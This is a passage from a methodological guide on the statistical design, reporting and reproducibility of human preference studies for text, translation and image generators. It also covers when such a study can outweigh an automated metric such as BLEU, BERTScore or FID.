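Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, measured how much statistical power researchers lose by treating the steps on a rating scale as equal. They fitted ordinal models to real ratings of machine-written text and used the results to simulate studies of two systems. Each simulated study had 50, 100 or 500 items, with 3 or 10 ratings per item, and every participant rated 25 items. They then analysed the same simulated data with both an ordinal mixed-effects model and a linear one, which treats the steps as equal.

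The ordinal model was always more likely than the linear model to detect the difference, especially when the difference was small and the ratings varied widely. With 50 items, it had about as much power as the linear model with 100. In the real data, 9 of the 12 estimated differences between systems were less than three-quarters of the average distance between thresholds. With 100 items and three ratings each, researchers needed the ordinal model to detect a difference of that size with 80% power, unless the ratings varied unusually little.

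The comparison somewhat favours the ordinal model, because Howcroft and Rieser generated their data from one. They also simulated only studies in which the systems really differed, so the results don't show how often each model gives a false positive. They simulated separate ratings of each output, not graded comparisons, but the same formula suits graded comparisons, and fitting it requires no extra votes. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* had recommended the linear mixed-effects model used in the comparison, so the power estimates in that paper may differ from what an ordinal analysis would achieve.

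### Testing many things at once

A study with four baselines and three criteria, like Nishida's, allows 12 tests. If all the models are equal and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95^12 = 46%

Tests that share prompts and raters are usually correlated, which tends to make the chance of at least one false positive lower than with independent tests. That chance still stays well above 5% unless the tests are nearly identical, so a paper that highlights its one significant win out of 12 tests provides little evidence of a real difference.

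The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 12 tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.0042, so the invented team's uncorrected 0.008 would fail. *Holm's method* gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf method for 30 or more items, because it accounts for the correlation between tests and so can be less strict.

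A team can also choose one baseline and one criterion as its main comparison before collecting votes, then test that comparison at the full 5% significance level. It can then treat the other 11 results as ideas to test in later studies.

The story study didn't adjust its 18 intervals for the number of comparisons. Five of the intervals exclude 50%, but about one would do so by chance even if there were no real preferences. Some of the five probably reflect real preferences, but the unadjusted intervals can't show which.

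### Choices made after seeing the votes

Testing votes repeatedly as they come in, and stopping at the first significant result, makes a false positive more likely. Suppose a team plans to collect up to 150 votes, tests them after every 30, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. If the two models are equally good, the team will report a winner about 14% of the time. With ten evenly spaced tests, the figure is about 19%. A team that wants the option of stopping early can set a stricter threshold in advance. For five evenly spaced tests, using a threshold of about 0.016 each time keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

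Dropping a rater afterwards can change the result even more. With the three raters from before, dropping the one who liked the new model least leaves 54 votes against 26, and a sign test gives a p-value of 0.002. Dropping the one who liked it most leaves 46 against 34 and a p-value of 0.22. The team could find a plausible reason to exclude either rater, such as fast clicking or poor agreement with the others. This can bias the result even if the team is honest, because people look harder for faults in data they find disappointing.

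The team also has to choose how to count ties. It could drop them, split them between the models, or add them to its own model's wins, for a total of 70% of votes. Equal models would be expected to reach 60% by that last method, so it would be wrong to test the 70% against 50%. Doing so gives a p-value of about one in a million.

Two tie rules, two ways of excluding raters and three criteria give 12 possible analyses of the same votes. If the paper mentions only one, readers can't apply a Bonferroni correction because they don't know how many the team tried.

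### Registering the plan and sharing the votes

*Advance registration* means publishing a dated plan before collecting any votes. For a pairwise study, one page is enough to state the main criterion and baseline, the number of prompts and raters, when voting stops, which raters the team will exclude, how it will count ties and which test it will run. The team can still try other analyses, but readers can tell them apart from the planned one. A registered plan can still be flawed, for example if it applies a sign test to 150 correlated votes and always shows the team's own model on the left.

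Sharing the raw votes lets others correct some of those mistakes. The file needs one row per vote, with the prompt, an anonymous rater number, the side each model appeared on, the answer and the time it took. It should also include any excluded votes, with the reason for each exclusion. The stories and anonymised votes from the story study are public, so anyone can check how much the result depends on the seven readers.

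With such a file, readers of the invented study could calculate ρ instead of assuming it is 0.3. They could also recalculate the win rate under every tie rule and leaving out each rater in turn. They could see whether the new model had always been on the left, but if it had, they would need another study to find out how many of its votes were due to that position.

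## What published studies report and whether their results repeat

Many papers omit even basic facts, such as how many people voted. Two audits from June 2026 measured how often this happens in research on language technology.

### Two audits of published papers

Mei and colleagues started with 9,172 papers from the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) between 2023 and 2025. They used language models to pick out papers in which people had evaluated long machine-written texts. Five readers then checked 284 of these papers by hand, all from 2024 and 2025, for 20 facts that matter for repeating a study. The median paper reported seven of them. These counts are generous because the readers gave credit for any information, even if it was not enough.

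Of the 284 papers, 15% didn't give the number of outputs judged, and 23% didn't give the number of raters. Among papers that gave these numbers, the medians were 170 outputs and three raters. Only 46% of papers reported agreement between raters, and about one in ten reported a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval. None used a power calculation to choose the size of the study.

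These figures cover every kind of human evaluation, but they give an idea of what a typical pairwise study could detect. If three people each judge the same 170 pairs without ties, and the correlation between votes on a pair is 0.3, as in the invented study, their 510 votes are equivalent to about 319 independent ones. That is enough to detect a true win rate of about 58%, which is respectable, but the result describes only those three people's preferences. Of the papers that described their raters, 31% used students and 13% used their own authors.

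The audit's readers recorded only the first human evaluation in each paper, and the researchers measured agreement between readers on just five papers. Agreement on yes-or-no questions was 81% (kappa 0.51) according to the methods section, but 73% (kappa 0.54) according to a sample paragraph that the researchers offer as a model of good reporting. At either level, the finding that no paper used a power calculation is probably correct, because such calculations are easy to recognise, but the finding that 52% of papers described their guidelines is less certain.

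In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to cover more papers. They extracted 2,667 tasks that people had carried out in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025. In over half of these tasks, people evaluated a model's output. In most of the others, they labelled data for a new dataset.

Papers described model evaluations less fully than dataset building throughout the period. They more often left out how researchers recruited, paid and trained the raters and checked the quality of their answers. Readers need these details more when judging a preference study, because the votes are often the main evidence for the paper's claim. Across all tasks, only 19% of descriptions mentioned training and 24% mentioned how well raters knew the language.

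Papers in the audit stated the raters' level of expertise for only 47% of tasks. The audit reports that 86.5% of tasks came with information about expertise, but this figure is misleading because it includes the roughly 40% of tasks that the model classified as needing no special knowledge.

The two audits overlap enough to check one against the other. The table gives the share of tasks or papers that reported each fact, calculated from the published counts:

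| Fact reported | Kunilovskaya and colleagues, 2018–2021 | Kunilovskaya and colleagues, 2022–2025 | Mei and colleagues, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items judged | 88% | 85% | 85% |
| Number of raters | 49% | 68% | 77% |
| Guidelines for raters | 20% | 40% | 52% |
| A measure of agreement | 34% | 42% | 46% |
| Payment | 37% | 63% | 29% |

The audits' results are similar for the first four facts, though Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted guidelines only if another team could work from them. The results differ widely on payment, partly because Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted payment as reported even when the work was unpaid, including when authors did the rating themselves. Reporting has generally improved, but the share of tasks for which papers gave the number of raters per item fell from 69% to 63%. Readers need that number to allow for correlated votes.

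The larger audit depends on how well Gemini read the papers. Its answers matched a set of carefully checked human answers 79.9% of the time (alpha 0.606), about as often as two people working separately matched each other (79.2%, alpha 0.585). However, it matched individual people's unchecked answers only 74.8% of the time. Gemini matched the checked answer on the purpose of the task in 80% of tasks, but on who the raters were in only 59%, so the audit's comparison between model evaluation and dataset building is more reliable than its findings about who the raters were.

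The checked set contained only 41 papers, and about 10% of them concerned open-ended generation, compared with 44% in the full audit. The researchers searched for papers that mentioned human annotation in their titles or abstracts. Such papers may describe it more fully than others, so the true reporting rates could be lower. Neither audit covers image generators in general, but Otani's smaller survey found similar gaps there.

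### What a reader can check in one image study

*It Takes Two to Tango* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2025) describes its human study fairly completely, so readers can find problems for themselves. The paper introduced SE2P, a method that runs two processors side by side to improve images when a generator is limited to a few steps. In the study, 33 people compared SE2P's images with ordinary ones from the same generator. Each person judged 25 pairs for each of three generators, for a total of 2,475 votes. The two images in a pair shared a random seed and appeared in random order, and raters had to choose one.

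SE2P won 65%, 64% and 61% of the votes on the three generators. The first row of the results gives higher figures, 88%, 91% and 76%, which are the shares of raters who chose SE2P in most of their pairs. Counting raters this way exaggerates a lead, as majority voting does. If every vote had a 61% chance of going to SE2P, about 86% of raters would choose it in most of 25 pairs.

The exact percentages imply two different numbers of raters. The paper gives the second and third shares of raters as 91.18% and 76.47%, which match 31 and 26 people out of 34. No whole number out of 33 produces either figure. But the average shares of votes for the same two generators, 63.64% and 60.61%, fit 33 people who each judged 25 pairs, not 34. The mistake is probably harmless, but only the raw votes could show how many people took part.

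The paper doesn't include a significance test, but readers can attempt one. On the third generator, SE2P won about 500 votes and lost 325. If the votes were independent, *z* would be 6.1, which is very strong evidence. But the paper's wording suggests that everyone saw the same 25 pairs. If the 33 votes on each pair had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 32 × 0.3, or 10.6, and the 825 votes would carry only as much information as 78 independent ones. Then *z* would fall to 1.9 and the p-value would rise to about 0.06. The results for the other two generators remain significant under the same assumption. With results for each pair, readers could measure the correlation instead of assuming it.

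The instructions that Cisneros-Velarde printed show that the 61% for the third generator mixes two criteria, subject match and image quality. This generator draws a named subject, such as a poodle. Raters were told to choose the image that better matched the subject, and to consider quality only if both images matched equally well. The main text, however, describes all three comparisons as judgments of image quality.

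For the other two generators, which produce faces, participants were asked which image was more appealing and of better quality. Cisneros-Velarde observes that SE2P tends to increase contrast, brightness and colour vividness. The votes support a claim that people prefer these images, but they can't establish whether the faces were also more realistic, the same difficulty the invented team faced.

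The choice of generators matters too. Cisneros-Velarde left a fourth generator, Stable Diffusion, out of the human study because the method's effect on its images was hard to judge by eye. The paper discloses this, so readers know that the win rates come from the three generators on which the author had already seen an improvement. The paper doesn't report how the author recruited the raters or how often the raters agreed.

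An appendix lists the sizes of some earlier human studies of image generators:

| Model | People | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| GLIDE (2022) | Not reported | 2,500 |
| Latent diffusion (2022) | Not reported | Not reported |
| SR3 (2023) | 50 | 50 per person, but unclear how they were divided among 12 studies |
| ControlNet (2023) | 12 | 240 rankings of five images |
| RAPHAEL (2023) | Not reported | Unclear |
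| SE2P (2025) | 33 | 2,475 |

The latent diffusion paper, which introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion, refers readers to the SR3 study for its procedure. The SR3 study doesn't explain how it divided its 50 people among its comparisons, so the total could be up to 30,000 votes. Cisneros-Velarde concludes that the field has no standard for the number of raters or how much work each one does.

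Other recent studies differ in what they let readers check. Nishida's video paper gives wins, losses and ties, so anyone can recalculate its win rates under another tie rule. The study of GPT-5's short stories published its votes, so readers can also test whether one rater's votes decided the result. Readers can do neither with SE2P, although it had more raters than the other two studies combined.

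### How few studies anyone could repeat

Missing details would matter less if authors could supply them on request. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) found out how often they can in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*. The work belongs to ReproHum, a project that investigates what makes human evaluations repeatable. The researchers searched ACL papers from 2018 to 2022 for human evaluations that other laboratories could run again:

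| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Matched the search | 177 |
| Suitable, and affordable to repeat | 116 |
| Author replied | 45 |
| Author could supply the main details | 20 |
| All necessary details available | 15 |

Fewer than 5% of the 116 suitable papers had published enough for someone to repeat the study without help. The number of raters was unclear in 59 of them (51%), close to what Gemini found for the same period. Many of the authors who replied couldn't help, most often because they had been graduate students at the time, had since moved on and hadn't kept the files. Even after long exchanges, the researchers sometimes couldn't learn which outputs the raters had seen or whether the order of the outputs was random.

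From the 15 remaining papers, the researchers chose six experiments to repeat. While preparing them, they found errors in five that made repeating them hard to justify. Thomson, Reiter and Belz reported in 2024, in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, that every experiment selected for the project had flaws. In some, a coding error showed raters outputs from the wrong systems. Other teams excluded raters or answers without a fixed rule, or published incorrect numbers.

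Six experiments are too few to estimate how common such errors are. The 13% of papers that remained after the search also doesn't measure how many results are true, since a study that nobody can repeat may still be correct. But people found the errors only when they tried to repeat the experiments, so reviewers and readers of the original papers had little chance of noticing them.

ReproHum had to change its plan because of these findings. Its roughly 20 partner laboratories now correct and standardise an experiment first, then run it twice and compare the two new results with each other. If the results match, the corrected procedure is repeatable, but this doesn't confirm the original result, which came from a different procedure.

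### What it means for a result to repeat

Researchers don't agree on what counts as a successful repeat. Belz, Shimorina and colleagues found in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) that definitions were becoming more varied. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adopts a useful scheme from Cohen and colleagues that separates reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. In the invented study, the value is the 62.5% win rate, the finding is that raters prefer the new model, and the conclusion is that the metric fails to capture what people value.

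The standard that a team chooses can decide whether its repeat succeeds. Suppose that the new model's true win rate is exactly 62.5%, and that a second team runs a study of the same size with new prompts, again with a correlation of 0.3 between votes on a prompt:

| Requirement for success | Chance of meeting it |
|---|---|
| The new model wins more decisive votes than the baseline | 99% |
| The new model wins significantly | 64% |
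| The second win rate is within 5 points of the first | 66% |

A non-significant repeat would therefore be weak evidence against the first study. Differences between the two panels of raters would lower all three figures. A successful repeat can also mislead. If both teams always show the new model on the left, or both ask a question that favours saturated colours, the second study will tend to reproduce the first one's bias along with its win rate.

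*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (2023), also from the ReproHum researchers, surveys attempts to repeat human evaluations of language technology. It finds "worryingly low" similarity between the original and repeat studies, both in their scores and in the findings those scores support. It estimates that other researchers could repeat about 5% of human evaluations from public information, and about 20% with the authors' help. The surveyed attempts come from this unusually well-documented minority, so other evaluations may be no more repeatable.

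Some findings repeat with different raters, as the ranking of search systems mostly did in Parry's study. In Zhang's 2024 study of video models, trained recruits reproduced the crowd's ranking, but untrained ones did not. Papers mention training for fewer than one task in five, so another team could easily repeat such a study without it and wrongly blame the original result when the ranking changed.

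### What a paper must disclose

Readers can judge a small preference study only if the paper gives at least the following:

- The exact question that raters answered for each comparison. Without the printed instructions, nobody would know that the third SE2P comparison put subject match before quality.
- The number of prompts, people and votes, and which people judged which pairs. The SE2P result on one generator looks overwhelming or doubtful depending on whether everyone saw the same 25 pairs.
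- Who the raters were, how the team found them and what training they had. Zhang's untrained recruits ranked the models differently from the trained ones.
- How the team assigned the order or side of the outputs. Belz and colleagues sometimes couldn't establish this even by asking the authors.
- Wins, losses and ties for each rater and each prompt, preferably as a file of votes. The published SE2P percentages imply 33 raters in one row and 34 in another.
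- How the team chose the sample size, which test it ran, and every model, rater or vote that it left out, with the reason. None of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues read had based its sample size on a power calculation, and ReproHum found teams excluding answers without a fixed rule.
- The outputs themselves and the code that displayed them, in a public archive. Some of ReproHum's experiments had shown raters the wrong outputs, and many authors no longer had the files that would reveal such a mistake.

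## When a human study can overrule an automated metric

The invented team's raters preferred the new model, but the automated metric scored the baseline higher, and the team blamed the metric. Human studies and metrics tend to be wrong for different reasons. A small panel can prefer the worse model by chance, which more votes would correct. When a metric ranks the worse model higher, it is usually because it measures the wrong thing, so scoring more outputs repeats the error.

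### Noisy people and biased metrics

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, measured error from both bias and noise. They describe human judgments as unbiased but noisy, meaning that any one study may be off, but the average over many repeats equals the true difference between two systems. Metrics give nearly the same result on every new set of outputs, but their bias can make that result wrong. If the bias is small enough, a metric can identify the better system more often than a small human study does.

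They tested this on two sets of human ratings. One came from WMT, an annual machine translation competition, and covered 261 systems from 2016 to 2019, which formed 1,324 pairs. Crowd workers and researchers had rated translations from 0 to 100, with roughly 1,300 to 5,600 ratings per system. The other set covered 17 summarisation systems, which formed 136 pairs. It had 100 summaries from each system and three expert ratings per summary.

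Nobody knows for certain which system in a pair is better, so Wei and Jia bootstrapped the ratings and treated the system that won most often as the better one. They then split each method's errors into three parts:

observed error = bias + *c*₁ × variance + *c*₀ × noise

*Bias* is the share of pairs on which the method's usual choice is wrong. *Variance* is how often the method's choice on a particular sample differs from its usual choice. *Noise* is how often the human ratings used as the answer key rank the wrong system higher. The weight *c*₁ is 1 when the usual choice is right and −1 when it is wrong, because differing from a wrong choice helps. The weight *c*₀ is near zero when the method's choices are close to random.

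| Method | Wrong on translation pairs | Bias alone | Wrong on summarisation pairs | Bias alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the full human study | 6.5% | 0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| BERTScore | 10.2% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 33.8% |
| BLEU | 14.1% | 12.7% | – | – |
| ROUGE | – | – | 29.6% | 29.4% |

Nearly all of the metrics' error was bias. In translation, BERTScore was as accurate as a human study with about 600 ratings per system, so a smaller study would have been wrong about which system was better more often than BERTScore was. In summarisation, ROUGE, which counts word sequences shared with reference summaries, was wrong about 30% of the time, and BERTScore was wrong more often. A metric's accuracy in one field is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy in another.

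The figure of 600 refers to ratings of single translations and doesn't convert directly into pairwise votes, but votes have a break-even point too. Suppose a metric has a sign accuracy of 80%, meaning that it names the better of two models on 80% of pairs. If the better model's true win rate is 60%, a study needs about 18 independent decisive votes to be right equally often. It needs about 71 votes at 55%, and about 440 at 52%. The metric's advantage is greatest when the study is small and the models are close, which are the two settings that Wei and Jia identify. (The metric will probably also be less accurate on close pairs, which lowers the break-even point.)

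Even with ideal raters, a study needs many ratings to tell close systems apart. Wei and Jia calculated how many it would need if every rater gave each translation exactly the average score that people in general would give it. Detecting a difference of one point out of 100 would still take at least 10,000 ratings. The top five Chinese–English systems at WMT in 2019 were less than three points apart.

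BERTScore differences were significant for over half of the pairs whose human ratings did not differ significantly. Significance here means only that the metric would probably score the same system higher on new translations, which a biased metric can do even when that system is worse.

Many human studies in industry are too small to settle a disagreement with an automated metric. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, examined 4,004 comparisons that Microsoft's translation group had run over two years, typically with about 600 ratings per system. In the ten translation directions with the most comparisons, at most about a quarter of the results were significant.

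### Whose judgment counts as unbiased

Wei and Jia's comparison assumes that crowd raters are unbiased. Their answer key comes from the same ratings, so it includes any preference the raters share, and a metric that correctly disagrees with the raters counts as wrong. Wei and Jia acknowledge this, pointing out that professional linguists score translations differently from crowd workers and that asking about grammar instead of meaning has changed the ranking of systems.

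Human evaluation and automated metrics have also changed since 2019. WMT now relies on professionals who mark the errors in each translation (Kocmi, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*), and metrics increasingly rely on large language models. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 automated scorers on 16 language pairs. Scorers based on language models were best at identifying the better of two systems, but older methods that compare a translation with a human reference, including BERTScore, were better at scoring individual passages.

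The second finding may not hold everywhere. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a Cohere translation model, used 24,000 human-rated passages in ten languages and found that LLM judges also beat older metrics on individual passages. It cites the WMT results as agreeing, although those results show the opposite for individual passages.

Finding the errors remains much harder than picking the better system. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that the best automated scorers at WMT 2025 reached 9% to 13% on a measure of locating errors, compared with 47% for people. The break-even figure of 600 ratings is for crowd workers and an older metric, so it doesn't show how a professional panel compares with a current LLM judge.

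### When new ratings sided with the metrics

To test whether automated metrics or human rankings were right when they conflicted, Mathur, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, looked for pairs of systems in the 2020 WMT competition on which every metric disagreed with the human ranking. They then hired ten professional linguists to rate some of these systems again.

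| Translations rated | OPPO | Tohoku | Human translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, original raters | 84.6 | 81.5 | – |
| German–English, professionals | 81.0 | 81.7 | – |
| English–German, original raters | 87.4 | 88.6 | 85.1 |
| English–German, professionals | 73.7 | 74.7 | 84.1 |

In German–English, crowd workers had rated the OPPO system about three points above Tohoku, while all the metrics scored Tohoku higher. The professionals rated Tohoku 0.7 points above OPPO. Mathur and colleagues conclude that metrics can help identify bad human ratings.

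The new ratings make OPPO's original lead doubtful, but they don't show that Tohoku was better. The paper gives no significance test for the 0.7-point difference, and by Wei and Jia's calculation, detecting a difference that small would take more than 10,000 ratings. The crowd workers compared each translation with a reference translation, while the professionals compared it with the German original, so either the new raters or the new task could explain the change. Mathur and colleagues also list a second pair of German–English systems on which all the metrics disagreed with people, but they report no new ratings for it.

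*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) provides much stronger evidence. Professional translators re-rated translations of 1,418 English–German and 2,000 Chinese–English passages from the same competition. Six translators worked on each language pair, and each passage received three ratings. The translators marked every error they found, up to five per passage. A major error usually counted for five points and a minor error for one point.

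Almost every automated metric matched the professionals better than the original WMT human ratings did. The original ratings put 14 of the 21 pairs of English–German systems (67%) and 18 of the 28 Chinese–English pairs (64%) in the same order as the professionals did. The average metric's correlation with the professionals implies agreement on about 82% of the English–German pairs and 72% of the Chinese–English pairs.

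Six professionals are a small panel, but a second panel largely reproduced their rankings. Freitag and colleagues had a separate group of six professionals per language pair score the same translations from 0 to 6. In English–German, the two panels disagreed about the order of only one of the 21 pairs of systems. In Chinese–English, they never put two systems in opposite orders, though the second panel had one tie. So the use of human raters doesn't fully explain the problem with the original WMT study. Its raters included crowd workers and researchers, and they gave less than one usable rating per passage on average.

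### Human parity and mistakes that people share with metrics

The same data bear on a long dispute over whether machines translate as well as people. In 2018, Microsoft researchers claimed that machines had matched human translators on Chinese–English news. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) explains that the claim rested on finding no significant difference between the ratings of machine and professional translations. As with the equivalence claims discussed earlier, such a result can mean that the raters failed to detect a difference. The paper questions the use of bilingual crowd workers, who may overlook subtle errors. It also objects to showing raters isolated sentences, since some errors are visible only in context, and it examines how the reference translations were made.

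Freitag's professionals did rate human translations above machine translations. In English–German, the two ordinary human translations averaged 0.75 and 0.91 error points per passage, and the best machine translation averaged 2.02. In Chinese–English, the human translations averaged 3.43 and 3.62, and the best machine translation averaged 5.03. These results are for 2020 systems, not current ones, but they are strong evidence against the earlier claim of parity.

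When Mathur and colleagues scored the English–German translations against an ordinary reference, the average metric placed the human translation below both OPPO and Tohoku, as the original raters had. The metrics ranked it first only when the reference was a paraphrase, which linguists had worded as differently as possible from an existing translation.

That paraphrase was also evaluated as a translation. WMT's raters ranked it last of ten, and most metrics scored it well below the machine translations, but Freitag's professionals ranked it above every machine translation. The researchers suspect that crowd raters prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. Metrics based on word overlap with a reference have a similar weakness, so agreement between raters and metrics can reflect a shared mistake.

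### When people were right about FID

Image research provides an example of the opposite. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) tested whether FID ranks image generators by how realistic their images look, using 41 models trained on four image datasets. Over 1,000 paid participants looked at one image at a time and judged whether it was real or generated, giving 207,000 answers in total. A model did well if people often mistook its images for real ones.

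By that measure, diffusion models, the type behind Stable Diffusion, were clearly the best on three of the four collections. FID often gave better scores to GANs, an older type of generator. On the fourth collection, which contained faces, people found GANs and diffusion models about equally realistic.

FID also rewards variety, so the disagreement could have arisen because diffusion models produced realistic but repetitive images. Stein and colleagues measured diversity separately and found that most diffusion models came closer to the diversity of the real images than GigaGAN did, even though GigaGAN had a better FID. The researchers also found that people weren't mistaking unusual real photographs for generated ones.

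FID probably matched people's judgments poorly because of the network it uses to describe images, which was trained to sort pictures into 1,000 categories of objects. In photographs of people, the features that most affected FID were usually not on the face. In pictures of bedrooms, the network responded mainly to a single object and little to the rest of the room. When the researchers kept the formula but replaced the network with DINOv2, which learned from images without category labels, the scores matched people's judgments much better.

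This is good evidence because the researchers found a cause and changed it. But they compared several replacement networks using the same human data, so DINOv2's agreement with people may be somewhat lower on new models. The experiment also tested realism, not preference. In another reversal, the developers of the image generator SDXL reported in 2023 that people preferred its images to those of earlier Stable Diffusion models, though its FID was worse. Both results could be correct because FID compares images with a set of real photographs and doesn't measure preference.

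### The invented study by Bayes' rule

In the invented study, the team has no second panel or replacement metric to settle whether its model is better. It can still use *Bayes' rule* to calculate how likely that is, given both the votes and the metric. The team starts with a probability and updates it for each piece of evidence.

The calculation needs an assumption about how far apart such models usually are. Suppose that the true preference margin comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation τ of 0.1. Neither model has an advantage at the start, and about two-thirds of such comparisons have a true win rate between 40% and 60%. If the study finds a margin of *d* with a standard error of *s*, the probability that the new model is better is

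Φ(*d* × τ / (*s* × √(τ² + *s*²)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a margin of 0.125 and a standard error of 0.054, which allows for correlated votes, this gives 97.8%, or odds of about 45 to 1.

The team then adds the metric, which ranks the baseline higher and has a sign accuracy of 80%. The metric would rank the baseline higher 80% of the time if the baseline were better, and 20% of the time if the new model were better. This result is therefore four times as likely if the baseline is better, so the team divides its odds by four. That leaves odds of about 11 to 1, or a 92% probability, that the new model is better.

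| Treatment of the votes | Win rate | Probability from votes alone | After the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent votes | 62.5% | 99.4% | 98% |
| Correlated votes (ρ = 0.3) | 62.5% | 97.8% | 92% |
| Also correcting for side | 57.7% | 89.3% | 68% |

The last row uses the one-sided placement and 55% left preference assumed earlier. Under those assumptions, the new model still has a 68% chance of being better, which is too low to conclude that the metric has failed.

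The result also depends on the metric's accuracy. If this were 91%, like BERTScore's in translation, the 68% would fall to 44%, and the metric would be more likely to be right than the study. If it were 71%, like ROUGE's in summarisation, the 68% would rise to 78%. The calculation should use the metric's accuracy on models of similar quality, which is often lower than its overall accuracy. In the 2020 competition, a metric called chrF, which counts shared sequences of letters, had a correlation of about 0.8 with human scores for English–Czech systems. The correlation fell to about 0.3 without the few systems that were much better or worse than the rest.

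The results also depend on the assumed margins between new models and their baselines. If those margins are usually smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the 92% falls to 80% and the 68% falls to 55%.

Finally, the formula treats the votes as unbiased once the known side preference is removed. The team could instead allow for a remaining bias of unknown direction with a standard deviation of 5 points. This would lower the 92% in the second row of the table to about 72%. More votes would reduce the standard error but not this bias.

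### When the two errors are not independent

Dividing the odds by four assumes that the raters and the metric err independently, but the translation cases show that they sometimes don't. Suppose that human studies of a certain size pick the better model 90% of the time and a metric does so 80% of the time. Both are wrong on 2% of pairs if their errors are independent, but might be wrong on 6% if they share a weakness, such as overrating literal translations.

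| Result | Chance that people are right, independent errors | Chance that people are right, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| People and metric agree | 97% | 93% |
| People and metric disagree | 69% | 78% |

If the study and the metric tend to make the same errors, their agreement is less convincing. A disagreement also favours the more accurate source more strongly, because many of the less accurate source's mistakes occur when both are wrong. If the metric were more accurate than the study, a disagreement would count more strongly against the study's result.

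Adding more metrics doesn't necessarily help. In the 2020 competition, all the metrics that compare words or letters put one English–Czech system far ahead of the rest, though people ranked it seventh. Most metrics based on neural networks scored it more or less correctly. The metrics in the first group shared the same error, so a team can't divide its odds by four for each metric that disagrees.

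The calculation is invalid if the raters and the metric measure different things, because Bayes' rule combines evidence about a single question. If the invented team's raters responded to vivid colours while the metric measured realism, the new model could be more appealing *and* less realistic. Neither source would then be wrong, and the 92% would not be the probability of anything useful. Criterion confounding of this kind seriously weakens a claim that a metric has failed.

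### One mistake doesn't discredit a metric

If a human study convincingly shows that a team's model is better when the metric ranks it lower, it overrules the metric for that pair of models but doesn't show that the metric is unreliable. A metric with 80% sign accuracy picks the wrong model in one pair out of five, so a single mistake is to be expected.

Showing that a metric is no better than chance takes many pairs of models. Suppose a team tests a metric on 20 independent pairs for which the better model is known. A metric with 80% accuracy would get 12 or fewer right only about 3% of the time, while a metric that picks at random would get 12 or fewer right 87% of the time. The team could therefore usually distinguish the two metrics with 20 pairs, but would have almost no chance of doing so with one.

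Published reversals are also a biased sample. If 50 teams compare models with a metric that is right 80% of the time, it will be wrong for about ten of them, and those ten have more reason to write about the result than the other 40. Mathur and colleagues picked pairs because people and metrics disagreed on them, so their results don't measure how often human ratings are wrong.

Stein and colleagues tested 41 models, which gave them enough evidence for a general claim that FID tended to underrate diffusion models. Their finding is a good reason to distrust FID when it ranks a GAN above a diffusion model, but a much weaker reason to reject its ranking of two diffusion models, since the same bias might affect both equally.

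### Conditions for overruling a metric

These cases suggest five conditions that a human study should meet before its authors set aside a metric on a given pair of models.

A human study can overrule a metric only if both address the same criterion and the raters are able to judge it. Stein's participants judged realism directly, and the researchers checked separately that variety didn't explain the disagreement with the metric. The SDXL comparison can support a claim that FID is a poor guide to preference, but not a claim that FID misjudges realism. WMT's crowd workers were asked about the right quality, translation accuracy, but the professionals' ratings suggest that the crowd workers often couldn't judge it.

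The study also needs more power when the metric points the other way. In a study the size of the invented one, if the result is only just significant, the chance that the new model is better is 85% after accounting for the metric. Suppose a team wants to be at least 95% sure despite the metric. If the true win rate is 60%, it needs about 250 independent decisive votes for an 80% chance of reaching that goal, compared with 196 for ordinary significance. If the metric is 91% accurate, it needs about 310.

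Nishida's style comparison between DeltaStyle and image warping comes close to passing this test with far fewer votes, because DeltaStyle won by 43 votes to 13. Even if the style metric, which favoured warping, were 80% accurate, the chance that raters in general prefer DeltaStyle's style would be over 99%, assuming independent votes. With a design effect of 2, it would be about 93%. The original German–English ratings at WMT look weaker. If detecting a one-point difference takes 10,000 ratings, detecting a three-point difference takes about 1,100, even with ideal raters. The test had only 785 passages with ratings for at least two systems.

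The study must balance the order of the outputs. Nishida randomised which side each output appeared on, and Stein's participants saw one image at a time, so neither result depends on a preference for the left. In the invented study, this condition alone accounts for the difference between 92% and 68%.

The paper must state how it counts ties. Dropping ties or splitting them evenly never changes which model leads, but counting them all for one model can. If a new model wins 45 votes, loses 60 and ties 45, raters "preferred or tied" it 60% of the time even though it lost. If a metric also favors the other model, the paper could then wrongly report that the metric conflicts with its raters. Nishida's paper meets this condition by reporting wins, losses and ties.

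The last condition is a known reason why the metric would fail on these particular models. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) describes a common one. Some developers had optimised their systems for the same metrics that produced the preliminary ranking, so their scores may overstate their quality. The organisers combined several metrics to reduce the problem, but they warn that different metrics often give similar scores and that developers may also have used LLM judges for optimisation. They consider human evaluation indispensable.

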